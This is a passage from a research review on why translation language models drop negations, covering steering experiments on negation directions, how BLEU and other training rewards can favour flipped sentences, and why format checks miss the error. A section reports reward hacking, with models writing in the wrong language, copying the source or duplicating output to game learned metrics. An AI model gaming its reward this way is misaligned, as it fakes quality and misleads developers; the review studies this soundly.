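Languages with little training data are another gap. Hossain and colleagues included two, Gujarati and Kazakh, but only in the comparison of quality scores, where negated sentences scored lower for Gujarati and higher for Kazakh. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. It has a separate label for negation that covers single negations, double ones such as "I never said I wouldn't go", and sentences of uncertain scope such as "Not everyone came". The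 plan calls negation the "historical #1 MT failure mode", but the 2020 error analysis does not support that ranking because Hossain and colleagues did not compare negation with other sources of error.

None of these studies measured how often the same model keeps negations before and after fine-tuning for translation. The closest comparison is in the 2024 test suite, where Llama 3 70B got 19 of 19 negation sentences right and Tower-70B, a model of the same size that Unbabel trained specifically for translation, got 18. That difference is too small to be evidence that fine-tuning does harm.

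If fine-tuning doubled a model's error rate from 1 to 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 negated sentences for each version of the model to have a good chance of detecting the change, assuming the two versions translated separate samples. The DFKI suite has only 19 negated sentences, and the Flores-based set has 216.

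## How a language model carries negation from one language to another

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted negation errors as groundwork for studying what happens to a negation inside a model between the source and the translation. Tang and colleagues had searched older systems for an internal sign of a dropped cue and found none. Nguyen's team instead altered the numbers inside six models while the models processed a sentence, then checked whether the translation changed polarity. It usually did, and the rest of the sentence stayed much the same.

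### Layers and activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer.

Layers also contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The token "happy" starts with the same numbers in "He is happy" and "He is not happy". A few layers later the numbers differ, because attention heads have copied in information from "not". After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

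Subtracting one activation from another gives a direction, which is the list of numbers to add to the first activation to get the second. Researchers can add a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observe the output. This technique, called steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### Two sets of paired sentences

To find a direction for negation, the team needed pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were negated. Their first dataset, Mini-minus-4, has 350 such pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, all written by a language model. A French pair is *Nous aimons cette chanson* ("We love this song") and *Nous n'aimons pas cette chanson* ("We do not love this song"). The English pairs avoid sentences like "She drinks tea", because the negative would need "does" as well as "not".

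Each language has 150 pairs for computing the direction, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. No negated verb or adjective appears in more than one group, so a direction that works on the test pairs cannot depend on particular words.

FLORES-minus-4, the set of longer sentences from Flores-200, was used only for testing. One language model wrote the reversed versions, and a second rejected any item in which the same statement was not negated in all four languages.

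### Steering one sentence

For each pair, the researchers recorded the activation of the negated verb or adjective at one layer, and of the same word in the affirmative sentence. They then averaged the differences:

d = mean(h_neg − h_pos)

Here h_neg is the activation in the negated sentence and h_pos the activation in its affirmative partner. The partners share their subject, verb and tense, so most of what these contribute cancels out, and d is roughly the difference that negation makes. During translation, the team replaced the activation h of every source token at that layer with h + αd, where a positive α adds negation and a negative α removes it. They tried absolute values of 2, 4 and 6 for α.

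One of their Chinese sentences reads, word for word, "we not willing participate discussion". Without steering, Qwen3 4B translated it as "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion." The researchers then gave the model the same instruction and sentence, but subtracted a multiple of d from the activations of the Chinese tokens at the chosen layer. They did not alter the activations of the instruction or the English output directly. This time the model wrote "We want to participate in the discussion."

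Steering reversed the meaning of the translation for 30 of the 44 Chinese sentences that the models had translated with a negative prefix or an opposite word. It also turned "Colleagues rarely order takeout" into "Colleagues often order takeout". The unsteered translations have no separate "not" to delete, so the direction must affect more than the choice of that word.

### Flip rates within and across languages

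On the short test sentences, a steered translation counted as a successful flip if it gained or lost a negation cue as intended, was in the requested language, avoided heavy repetition and resembled the model's own translation of the opposite sentence. The team left out sentences whose polarity the unsteered model had already lost. Under these rules, a successful removal usually reverses the meaning and still passes a basic format check.

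The table gives the percentage of sentences to which steering added a negation, then the percentage from which it removed one. The model translated English sentences into Vietnamese and sentences in other languages into English.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
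| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

A direction from one language also worked on the others. Averaged over language pairs, directions taken from another language added a negation in 80 to 95 percent of sentences, depending on the model, and removed one about as often. Some pairs had weaker results. For example, Llama's French direction removed only 43 percent of English negations and 49 percent of Chinese ones.

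The directions for different languages are similar but not identical. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, pairs of languages scored between 0.48 and 0.82. These scores exclude one extreme number in each Gemma model. In the two larger Gemma models, including it raised the average similarity from about 0.65 to 0.96, although removing it hardly changed the effect of steering.

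### A single feature for negation

An activation mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. The dictionaries in this study held about 16,000 to 64,000 features, with roughly 50 to 150 active at a time.

Nguyen's team looked for a single feature that could replace the whole negation direction, and found one in each of the three models they tested. The feature in Gemma 3 4B is active mainly on the negation cues themselves, such as "not" in English, *không* in Vietnamese, and both halves of *ne ... pas* in French. Steering with this feature alone succeeded at least 91 percent of the time in all four languages, both for adding negation and for removing it. Llama's feature was less reliable, removing only 57 percent of Vietnamese negations.

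Gemma's feature was also active on the Chinese word for "very" in 41 places in affirmative sentences, probably because that word sits where "not" would go. Most of the features the team tried had little effect on polarity, even though all of them were more active on negated sentences. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a similar pattern for features that start a translation. In each of two Gemma models, 22 such features recurred across language settings, but only one had a consistent effect on translation quality. The steering results therefore matter more than the activity patterns, because a feature may be active at the right moment without affecting the translation.

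Earlier work had left it unclear whether languages share a representation of negation. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found that languages shared up to half of the most influential features for a grammatical concept. Negative polarity was one of the few concepts on which their two models disagreed. The researchers steered tense, number and gender in translations, but not negation.

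### New languages and natural sentences

The researchers then applied the English direction and the feature chosen on English, both unchanged, to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In each of the three models tested, the English direction added a negation in at least 86 percent of sentences and removed one in at least 88 percent.

Longer natural sentences were harder, at least for adding negation:

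| English direction, four source languages | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 to 95% | 99 to 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84 to 88% | 98 to 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 to 86% | 65 to 95% |

An LLM judge decided these cases. Human evaluators mostly agreed with its judgments, though they were somewhat lenient. Removal beat addition in all 12 combinations of model and language, but in only 13 of 24 on the short sentences.

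### What random disturbance does

Any large enough change to a model's activations might spoil a translation, so Nguyen's team repeated the short-sentence test with random directions. Each random direction had the same length as the real one, and the team applied it at the same layer with the same multiplier. They drew five for each setting and reported the median result. For adding a negation, the median was 0 percent for every model and language. For removing one, it was as follows:

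| Negations removed by random directions (%) | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The control, a random disturbance, showed that the real direction has a specific effect. In 14 of the 24 settings, the disturbance typically made the model drop at least one negation, but it did not typically make the model add one in any setting. The team infers that random disturbance can make a model drop a negation marker but not insert one.

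A plausible reason is that a disturbance can remove a negation just by weakening information that is already there, but to add one it has to push the activations in one particular direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The random disturbances were almost at right angles to that direction. A clause that loses its negation is usually still grammatical.

Language models may also default to affirmative clauses, as they do to English when producing output. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, disabled the attention heads that set the target language in Gemma 3 12B. The model could no longer write reliably in other languages but still produced English when English was the target, which they attribute to the dominance of English in its training. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, likewise found it easier to steer models towards English than away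 from it, but found that neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish. Affirmative clauses outnumber negated ones in ordinary text, so a model might produce the more common affirmative form when its handling of a negation is damaged, though nobody has tested this explanation.

The control is weak evidence for a general rule that negations are easier to lose than to add. The 8 percent is about seven sentences, from the smallest model. Nearly all the losses come from the Gemma models, and the extreme number in their activations may be the cause. That number makes up most of the length of the negation direction in the 4B and 12B versions. A random direction of equal length spreads that length over all the other numbers, so it disturbs them perhaps three times as strongly as the real direction does.

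Half of the losses are in Chinese, and some of those may be counting errors. The rules for the short sentences missed negations such as "dissatisfied", so if a random disturbance made the model switch to such a word, the switch could have been counted as a loss. This explains the losses in the other languages less easily. The results on natural sentences also suggest that models lose negation more easily than they add it, as does the older finding by Tang and colleagues that deleted cues fooled translation systems more often than inserted ones. Loss is probably easier, but these experiments don't give a good estimate of how much easier.

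### Negations that a model registers but does not use

A model can lose a negation even when its internal signal has not been weakened. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models English prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. The models favoured the right word for only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, against at least 92 percent of the affirmative ones. In more than 95 percent of pairs, inserting "not" shifted the odds in the right direction, but often not far enough to make the right word the more likely one.

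The team traced the failures to attention heads in later layers that promote familiar associations, such as "frog" after "amphibian", even when the prompt contains "not". Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about "not" had reached the negated word by the fourth layer. Middle layers then built a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" made "solid" more likely. The researchers found signs of this in over 80 percent of examples, and signs that the model was suppressing the negated idea in over 30 percent.

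Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give suppression a much larger role. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 percent of cases, the models still gave the answer to the question without "not", in this example "Madrid". They made this mistake more often when they were more confident in that answer. When they failed, the internal changes that negation normally causes were present but weaker. The two teams may disagree because their prompts leave different numbers of alternatives, with two obvious ones for "not gas" and every other city for "not Madrid".

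These failure rates do not carry over to translation. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst rate in that study, 71 percent, but it keeps nearly all negations when it translates. A translator has to reproduce the negation in the other language, but doesn't have to work out what it excludes. The way the failure happens may still carry over. A model can register a "not" and still produce the affirmative wording if something else favours that wording strongly enough.

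### Errors made on purpose

Lasnier's team also found that the heads responsible for the target language are mostly different from the heads that match the translation's meaning to the source's. When the team disabled the meaning heads, Gemma 3 12B still wrote English on request, but translated badly. A language check would have passed those outputs. Steering for polarity is even more selective, because it reverses only whether the clause affirms or denies and leaves the language and most of the content unchanged.

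A model can therefore drop a negation while keeping the rest of the sentence's meaning. It is unclear whether fine-tuning ever causes this error, because Nguyen's team induced it in general instruction-tuned models that otherwise rarely make it. Fine-tuning might weaken the negation direction, or leave it intact and strengthen a competing phrase in later layers, and either change could produce the same output. The team's directions also come only from plain verbal negation, so it is uncertain how well they would work on the "no more" in the rooms sentence.

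## What fine-tuning rewards, and how a negation can be lost in it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to improve a numerical objective. If dropping a negation barely changes that objective, training does little to prevent the error, and if dropping it happens to improve the objective, training encourages the error. Jelassi and colleagues trained copies of one small Llama model on three such objectives: cross-entropy for SFT, BLEU for reinforcement learning, and a comparison of internal activations for energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT).

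### Cross-entropy: the cue is one token among many

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a source x and a supplied translation with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the source and all the correct tokens before it.

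Suppose the supplied translation is *Il n'y a plus de chambres disponibles*, and suppose for simplicity that *n'* is one token. If the model gives *n'* a probability of 0.99 after *Il*, the loss grows by 0.01. If it gives 0.5, the loss grows by 0.69. The loss also grows by 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between *disponibles* and *libres*, two good words for "available". Uncertainty about whether there are any rooms therefore adds as much to the loss as uncertainty between two synonyms.

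Cross-entropy still penalizes a model for giving a negation cue low probability. If the model gives *n'* a probability of only 0.01, that adds 4.6 to the loss, which is a strong push to correct it. Cross-entropy is the only one of the three objectives that always scores the cue itself, in the place where the translator put it.

SFT does not check how the model continues after a mistake. During training, the token after *n'* always follows a correct beginning, even if the model would have written something else in place of *n'*. In use, the model continues from its own words. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is one of the main reasons Jelassi and colleagues give for looking beyond SFT. It probably explains little about dropped negations, though, because leaving out *n'* takes only one wrong choice after a correct beginning, and SFT trains the model on exactly such choices.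 Exposure bias could matter afterwards, because SFT does not train the model to repair a sentence that already begins *Il y a plus*.

### Reinforcement learning: one score for the whole sentence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a translation y and receives a reward R(x, y). Training tries to raise the average reward by following the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ]

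J is the average reward, E means the average over translations the model writes, and ∇ gives the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Changing the parameters this way makes each translation more probable in proportion to its reward.

Jelassi and colleagues used a common variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, set out its formulas for translation. The model writes a group of G translations of one source, with rewards r_1 to r_G, and each translation receives an advantage:

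A_k = (r_k − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far one update can change a translation's probability. It can also include a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Jelassi and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their BLEU training, which used groups of eight translations.

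All the tokens in a translation share one advantage, so if the translation scores well because of its nouns, training also reinforces its handling of the "not", even if the word was dropped. The advantage also compares translations only within a group, so if all eight drop the negation, there is no translation that keeps it for training to reinforce.

Translation researchers have used BLEU as a reward for about a decade. According to *RIVAL* (2025), they initially did so to train on the score they reported, which cross-entropy does not directly optimise, and to reduce exposure bias.

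### BLEU for the rooms sentence, by hand

BLEU's formula combines the matches for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

Here p_n is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, counting each run at most as often as the reference contains it. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. People usually multiply the result by 100.

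The calculation below uses the first sentence of each output and the reference *Il n'y a plus de chambres disponibles.* It splits text by the standard "13a" rules, which separate the full stop but keep *n'y* as one word, so the reference has eight words, counting the full stop. Matching is case-sensitive. A single p_n of zero would make the whole score zero, so exponential smoothing counts the first zero as half a match.

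| First sentence | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-trained: *Puis il y a plus de chambres.* | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 36.6 |
| EBFT: *Puis il n'y a plus d'espaces disponibles.* | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0.5/5 | 25.8 |
| SFT: *Puis il n'y a plus d'offres de chambres.* | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0.5/6 | 23.4 |
| Base model: *Il n'y a plus d'espaces disponibles.* | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 42.4 |

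The base model's sentence is one word short, so its score includes a brevity penalty of 0.87.

The flipped sentence scores higher on BLEU than the EBFT and SFT sentences, which have the right polarity, because it contains *a plus de chambres*, a four-word run that also appears in the reference. The EBFT and SFT sentences have the correct *n'y a plus*, but then *d'espaces* or *d'offres* breaks the run. A missing negation matters more than a slightly wrong noun, but BLEU doesn't account for this.

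If these four sentences were one GRPO group, the base model's sentence would get the highest advantage, +1.3, followed by the flip at about +0.6, the EBFT sentence at −0.8 and the SFT sentence at −1.1. Training would therefore make "there are more rooms" more probable and two ways of saying "there are no more rooms" less probable.

However, this result is fragile. The word *Puis* ("then") at the start turns *Il* into *il*, which no longer matches the reference. If capitals are ignored, the flip scores 38.3, the EBFT sentence 41.1 and the SFT sentence 36.9, so the flip no longer outscores both. BLEU also penalises the missing *n'* when nothing else differs. The flipped sentence with its negation restored, *Puis il n'y a plus de chambres*, would score 54.1, and adding it to the group would reduce the flip's advantage to about zero. BLEU therefore pushes a model towards the flip only when the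 model's other attempts have the right polarity but match the reference's wording poorly, which is more likely with a weak translator.

The BLEU-trained model's output scores only about 10 when the two extra Portuguese lines that the paper prints are included. A reward computed on everything the model wrote should have taught it to stop after one sentence, so either training failed to teach this or the reward left out the later lines.

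The training data contained no French, so BLEU cannot have rewarded this French sentence during training. The calculation shows what a BLEU reward can favour and makes the published error unsurprising, but it does not show that the reward caused the error. The reward could have caused it only if BLEU training in other languages taught the model a habit that carried over to French, such as attending more to content words than to small grammatical ones. This is possible but untested.

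### Matching activations

In EBFT, the model writes several continuations of a prompt, and the frozen copy of the original model reads each one. Activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers, joined into one long list of numbers, form the feature vector φ. For n continuations ŷ_1 to ŷ_n and a reference continuation y, the reward for continuation j is

r_j = 2 φ(ŷ_j) · φ(y) − (2 / (n − 1)) Σ φ(ŷ_j) · φ(ŷ_k), summed over all k other than j

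The dot denotes the dot product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. The first part rewards a continuation for resembling the reference, and the second reduces the reward for resembling the other continuations. Together they bring the average feature vector of the model's outputs closer to that of the reference. The translation runs used a rescaled version of this reward to keep a few dominant directions from outweighing the rest.

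This reward could well register polarity, because Nguyen and colleagues found that negation corresponds to a fairly consistent direction in the activations of several models, including a larger Llama. If *il n'y a plus* and *il y a plus* differ along such a direction inside the frozen copy, a continuation that drops the negation will resemble the reference less, even though almost all its words match. The reward might also penalize a wrong but related noun less than BLEU does.

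Several details of the experiment make this uncertain. For translation, each continuation was only four tokens long, so the frozen copy was never used to evaluate a whole sentence the model had written. Continuations started every two tokens along the reference, so each cue fell within some of them, but every continuation followed a correct beginning, as in SFT. In a programming experiment, Jelassi and colleagues also replaced the frozen copy's learned parameters with random ones, and performance fell only modestly. A network with random parameters has no learned representation of meaning, so much of EBFT's benefit there must have come from something else. Using a frozen model almost five times as large also made little difference.

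EBFT's objective can also include ordinary cross-entropy, and including some of it helped in the translation experiments. So even if EBFT does preserve negations better, the activations may not be the reason. It would be easy to test this directly by computing the reward for many pairs of continuations that differ only in polarity, then for pairs that differ only in a noun, and comparing the gaps. The single rooms sentence, which the SFT model also got right, cannot replace that test.

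### Translation models that exploit their metric

BLEU is an old metric with known weaknesses, so many developers use learned metrics as rewards instead. Learned metrics also have weaknesses, and models learn to exploit them. *RIVAL* describes this behavior, called reward hacking, as using flaws in a reward signal to improve the score without improving at the real task.

The clearest recent example comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, using MetricX as the reward. They had no reference translations, so MetricX compared each output with its source alone. Training raised the share of translations in the wrong language from 7.7 percent to 92.4 percent. One of their examples shows how MetricX can reward such outputs. The task was to translate a sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, and scores ran from −25 to a perfect 0. A Korean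 translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase of the source scored −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored highest, at −2.05.

A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation, so the second copy could pass for a reference that matched the first. The small model did this in every case, and the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

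The team then gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. This cut wrong-language outputs to 4 percent, but the translations were still too long, averaging 79 tokens compared with 62 in the references. So the researchers added a word-alignment score, which matches source words with translated words of similar meaning and subtracts points for unmatched words on either side. Average length fell to 65 tokens, and translation quality improved on several measures, including an LLM judge not used in training.

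Unlike a format check, the word-alignment score could detect a missing "not". In a ten-word sentence whose other nine words all have a match, one unmatched "not" would lower the team's combined reward by about one point, though this is inferred from the formula, not measured. The score might still miss the dropped negation in the rooms sentence, since *plus* could easily match "no more".

Exploitation also depends on the model. *TAPO* (2026) describes training two 3-billion-parameter models to translate mathematics problems into English before solving them. With xCOMET as the translation reward, the Qwen model learned to copy the source text for some languages. Its translation score, as judged by Gemini, fell from 84 to 51 for German and from 8 to 0 for Swahili. With the same reward, the Llama model's average score rose from 66 to 78. COMETKiwi, a learned metric that uses no reference, was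 more robust, and chrF++, which counts shared characters and words, gave the best average for both models.

Word-overlap rewards are better than learned metrics at penalizing untranslated output, because a German sentence shares few words with an English reference. But they barely penalize a translation that has lost only its "not", since almost all of its words still match. A developer who switches from a learned metric to an overlap score to prevent copying may therefore lose sensitivity to meaning.

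Choosing among finished translations can distort scores even without training. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 20 translations of each sentence, then used COMET to pick one. For English to Chinese, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Scores from metrics related to COMET were inflated too, so checking the result with a similar metric is falsely reassuring. A comparison with human ratings also showed the inflation.

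Pombal and colleagues found milder effects when a metric selected only the training data. They trained a small model on 80,000 of 10 million sentence pairs, chosen at random or by one of three learned metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Most other metrics also rated the filtered models above the random one, so the improvement was at least partly real.

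The same split between metrics appears, to a lesser degree, in the experiment the rooms sentence comes from. Averaged over the three test sets, BLEU training beat SFT on BLEU, 0.176 to 0.160, but lost on COMET, 0.697 to 0.717. BLEU training also lowered the average probability the model gave each correct token in held-out human translations, from roughly 15 percent to 9 percent, whereas SFT and EBFT both raised it. When the researchers sampled 16 translations and kept the best, the SFT model did better even on BLEU, which suggests that BLEU training narrowed the range of wordings the model produced.

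These exploits are crude. The model writes in the wrong language, copies the source, or repeats the translation. Researchers found them partly because a language detector or a length count reveals them. A model that had learned to drop negations would pass both tests.

A reward can also ignore negation or work against it. A metric that gives "rooms" and "no rooms" the same score does not favor either, so other influences can decide whether the negation is kept, such as a familiar phrase or a better match elsewhere in the sentence. In the rooms example, BLEU works against the negation because of how it scores the other words. A learned metric could do the same if it scored a fluent flip above a clumsy but correct translation. Preference training can also work against negation if the scorer that ranks Lumen's eight candidates misses a lost "not", because the flipped version can then become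 the preferred one in its pair. The way these methods work makes such an error possible, but the experiments above do not establish how often it happens.

### Training pairs that disagree about polarity

A model can also learn from its examples to drop negations. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If 3 percent of the translations of some negated phrase lack the negation, an SFT model that minimizes cross-entropy gives the affirmative version a probability of 3 percent. The model keeps the negation if it always picks the most probable token, but drops the negation about 3 percent of the time when it samples.

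Faulty references also affect the other methods. BLEU and EBFT both reward resemblance to the reference, so if the reference omits a "not", they reward the model for omitting it too. Rewards that use only the source avoid this problem but are open to the exploits that Liu and colleagues found.

It is hard to say how common such pairs are. Tang and colleagues estimated that about a sixth of their Chinese–English pairs had mismatched negative words, but that count includes many good translations, so real contradictions must be much rarer. Developers now filter their data with learned metrics, which removes contradictory pairs only if the metric gives them low scores. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, different metrics selected largely different pairs, so any one metric may miss some bad pairs.

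Bad training pairs are a weak explanation for the dropped negation in the rooms sentence. The training data consisted of human translations made for test sets, which should contain few contradictions. All three models were fine-tuned on the same data, and two kept the negation.

### Unfamiliar text, and small or compressed models

Informal writing is still difficult for translation systems. Kocmi and colleagues report that even the best systems of 2025 struggled with non-standard input in specialised tests. Negations could plausibly be dropped more often in noisy text, but those results concern robustness in general, and the rooms sentence contains nothing unusual.

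The language may have been a bigger problem than the style. Because the fine-tuning data contained no French, training on it could have made the model worse at a French construction it had known. The base model wrote *n'y a plus*, which fits this explanation, but so did the SFT and EBFT models after training on the same data. Overall, French translation improved with all three methods.

Small size alone doesn't explain dropped negations well, since Gemma 3 1B kept nearly all of them, but small models might still be more vulnerable to fine-tuning. Only the smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained wrote the translation twice. Models that translate poorly also produce more sentences that match the reference badly, and in those cases a version with its negation reversed can get a higher BLEU score.

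Compression is another possible cause, since developers often shrink a model before deploying it. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, and pruning removes parts of the network. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, compared many compressed versions of Gemma 3 12B. Storing parameters in 4 bits cut the model's size on disk to roughly a quarter with almost no loss of measured quality. For example, one 4-bit version scored 56.1 out of 100 on COMETKiwi when translating Czech to German, compared with 56.3 for the original. Heavy pruning seriously reduced quality, and methods that replace the network's large tables of numbers with simpler approximations lowered the score to between 24 and 32.

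These scores are averages from learned metrics that don't use reference translations, and they are a weak measure of negation errors. Suppose that reversing a sentence's meaning lowers its COMETKiwi score by 20 points, which is a guess. A model could then reverse one segment in 125 and its average would fall by only 0.16, about the difference between the 4-bit version and the original. Using a metric to choose translations makes the comparison even harder to interpret. One team generated four translations with its 4-bit model and picked the best with a learned metric. The model's score for English to Egyptian Arabic rose from 62.1 to 64.3, well above the uncompressed model's 61.5. Gowda and colleagues themselves warn that metrics of this kind can be gamed.

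Compression is also a suspect, though the evidence is indirect. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly disturbed activations, the models sometimes dropped a negation but hardly ever added one. Rounding the parameters also disturbs the activations, so it might cause the same kind of error. But Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used large disturbances, and those from good quantization are presumably much smaller. Whether 4-bit models drop more negations is an open question, which would be easy to test by having the original and compressed versions translate the same negated sentences.

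### "Negation Neglect" is a different problem

The term "Negation Neglect", from a 2026 paper of that name, refers to models coming to believe statements that were marked as false in their fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on reports that a certain hotel has closed, each labelled as untrue, might later tell a user that the hotel has closed. This is different from dropping a negation in translation, although the term sounds as if it could describe that too.

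In that case the negation was in the training text, and the error appears later as a false answer. In translation, the negation is in the sentence the model is translating, and the model doesn't need information about the hotel to carry it over. A model that would wrongly answer that the hotel has closed could still correctly translate "The hotel has not closed". A model could also drop the negation and write *il y a plus de chambres* even if it would correctly answer that the hotel is full. So evidence of Negation Neglect doesn't show that fine-tuned translators drop negations.

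## Why format checks and word-overlap scores miss a lost negation

Fine-tuning could make a model drop some negations in translation without the developers noticing, because the easiest and most common automatic tests are poor at detecting this error. Format checks don't measure meaning, and word-overlap scores penalize a missing "not" about as much as any other missing word.

### How format checks work

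Most format checks are a few lines of code. To check the language, developers use a small classifier such as fastText, which predicts a text's language from its words and letter sequences. Nguyen and colleagues accepted an output if the classifier's top prediction was the requested language, with at least 50 percent confidence. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, required 60 percent.

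A length check divides the output's length by the source's and flags unusual values. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) reports ratios close to 1 for all the models tested, once the prompt told them to output only the translation. A repetition check measures the share of distinct words in the output. Nguyen's team required at least 30 percent. That threshold easily rules out an Italian output quoted in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), which is just *aspetta* ("wait") repeated dozens of times.

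A program can detect truncation by checking whether the model stopped by itself or reached its length limit, and whether the final punctuation is missing. It can usually detect extra text by looking for a line break, a stock phrase such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation", or a label such as "Spanish:". The same test tends to catch a second translation, which also doubles the length of the output.

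The table shows the results of these checks on the BLEU-trained model's French line about the rooms, with the Portuguese that followed it removed, and on the same line with its negation restored. The source, "Then there are no more available rooms.", has 7 words and 39 characters.

| Check | *Puis il n'y a plus de chambres.* | *Puis il y a plus de chambres.* |
|---|---|---|
| Language | only French words | only French words |
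| Length ratio in words | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Length ratio in characters | 31/39 = 0.79 | 29/39 = 0.74 |
| Different words | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Ending | full stop | full stop |
| Extra text | none | none |

Both sentences pass every check. Only the character count differs, and a length-ratio limit tight enough to separate 0.74 from 0.79 would reject many good translations. The length ratio is also the only one of these checks that uses the source sentence, and it uses only its length. If the source had been "Then there are more available rooms.", the results would be almost identical, although the other sentence would then be correct.

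### A check that does look at the source

Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, built a check that uses a word aligner to match the words of a translation to those of the source. It flags any run of two or more translated words with no match, and it found all 695 stock introductions ("Sure! Here is...") in one of their test sets.

Small additions were much harder to detect. One Dutch translation changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" to North Korea's programme, although the source sentence did not name the country. In a set of 197 English–Italian translations, 22 contained additions of this size. The check found 17 of them but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked. Most of those false alarms came from the aligner or from ordinary differences in wording, such as "get" being translated with three Italian words. The five additions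 it missed were each one word long, according to the paper. Flagging single words would have caught them but produced too many false alarms.

This check would also pass the reversed rooms sentence, because a dropped negation leaves an unmatched word in the source rather than in the translation. One could run an aligner in the other direction to look for omissions, but the same difficulty would probably return, since a negation cue is often a single short word and aligners routinely leave single words unmatched.

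### Reversed translations that passed on purpose

The steering experiments by Nguyen and colleagues offer a controlled test of format checks, though the team designed them for another purpose. To be sure they had reversed a translation rather than wrecked it, the researchers counted a flip on the short sentences only if the output also passed the language and repetition checks described above, had between 2 and 200 words, and scored at least 30 out of 100 on chrF against the model's own translation of the opposite sentence.

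Between 74 and 100 percent of the attempts to remove a negation met all these conditions, depending on the model and the language, so at least that share of the outputs had lost a negation and still passed the checks on form. Human evaluators then reviewed the outputs of one model, Gemma 3 4B, and rejected one of the more than 700 short translations that the rules had counted as clean flips.

The last condition checks content, but the flips passed it too. It compares the output with a sentence that means the opposite of the source, so it can show that the output still refers to rooms and uses the right verb, but it can't detect the reversal.

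The team chose the layer and strength of the steering by how many flips met the rules, which favours tidy output, so these percentages don't estimate how often accidental flips would pass. A model that drops negations because training has damaged it may well produce messier output. But the experiment does show that a model can lose a negation while the rest of its output looks normal.

### What format checks are good for

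Format checks are still worth running because the failures they detect are common. Some of the 15 models that Qian and Scherrer tested answered a standard translation prompt with explanations, which interfered with automatic scoring. The researchers wrote two stricter prompts and kept the one with the highest "clean translation rate", the share of outputs with no explanation and no text in the wrong language. This metric is purely format-based, and they sensibly used it to choose a prompt rather than to judge the translations.

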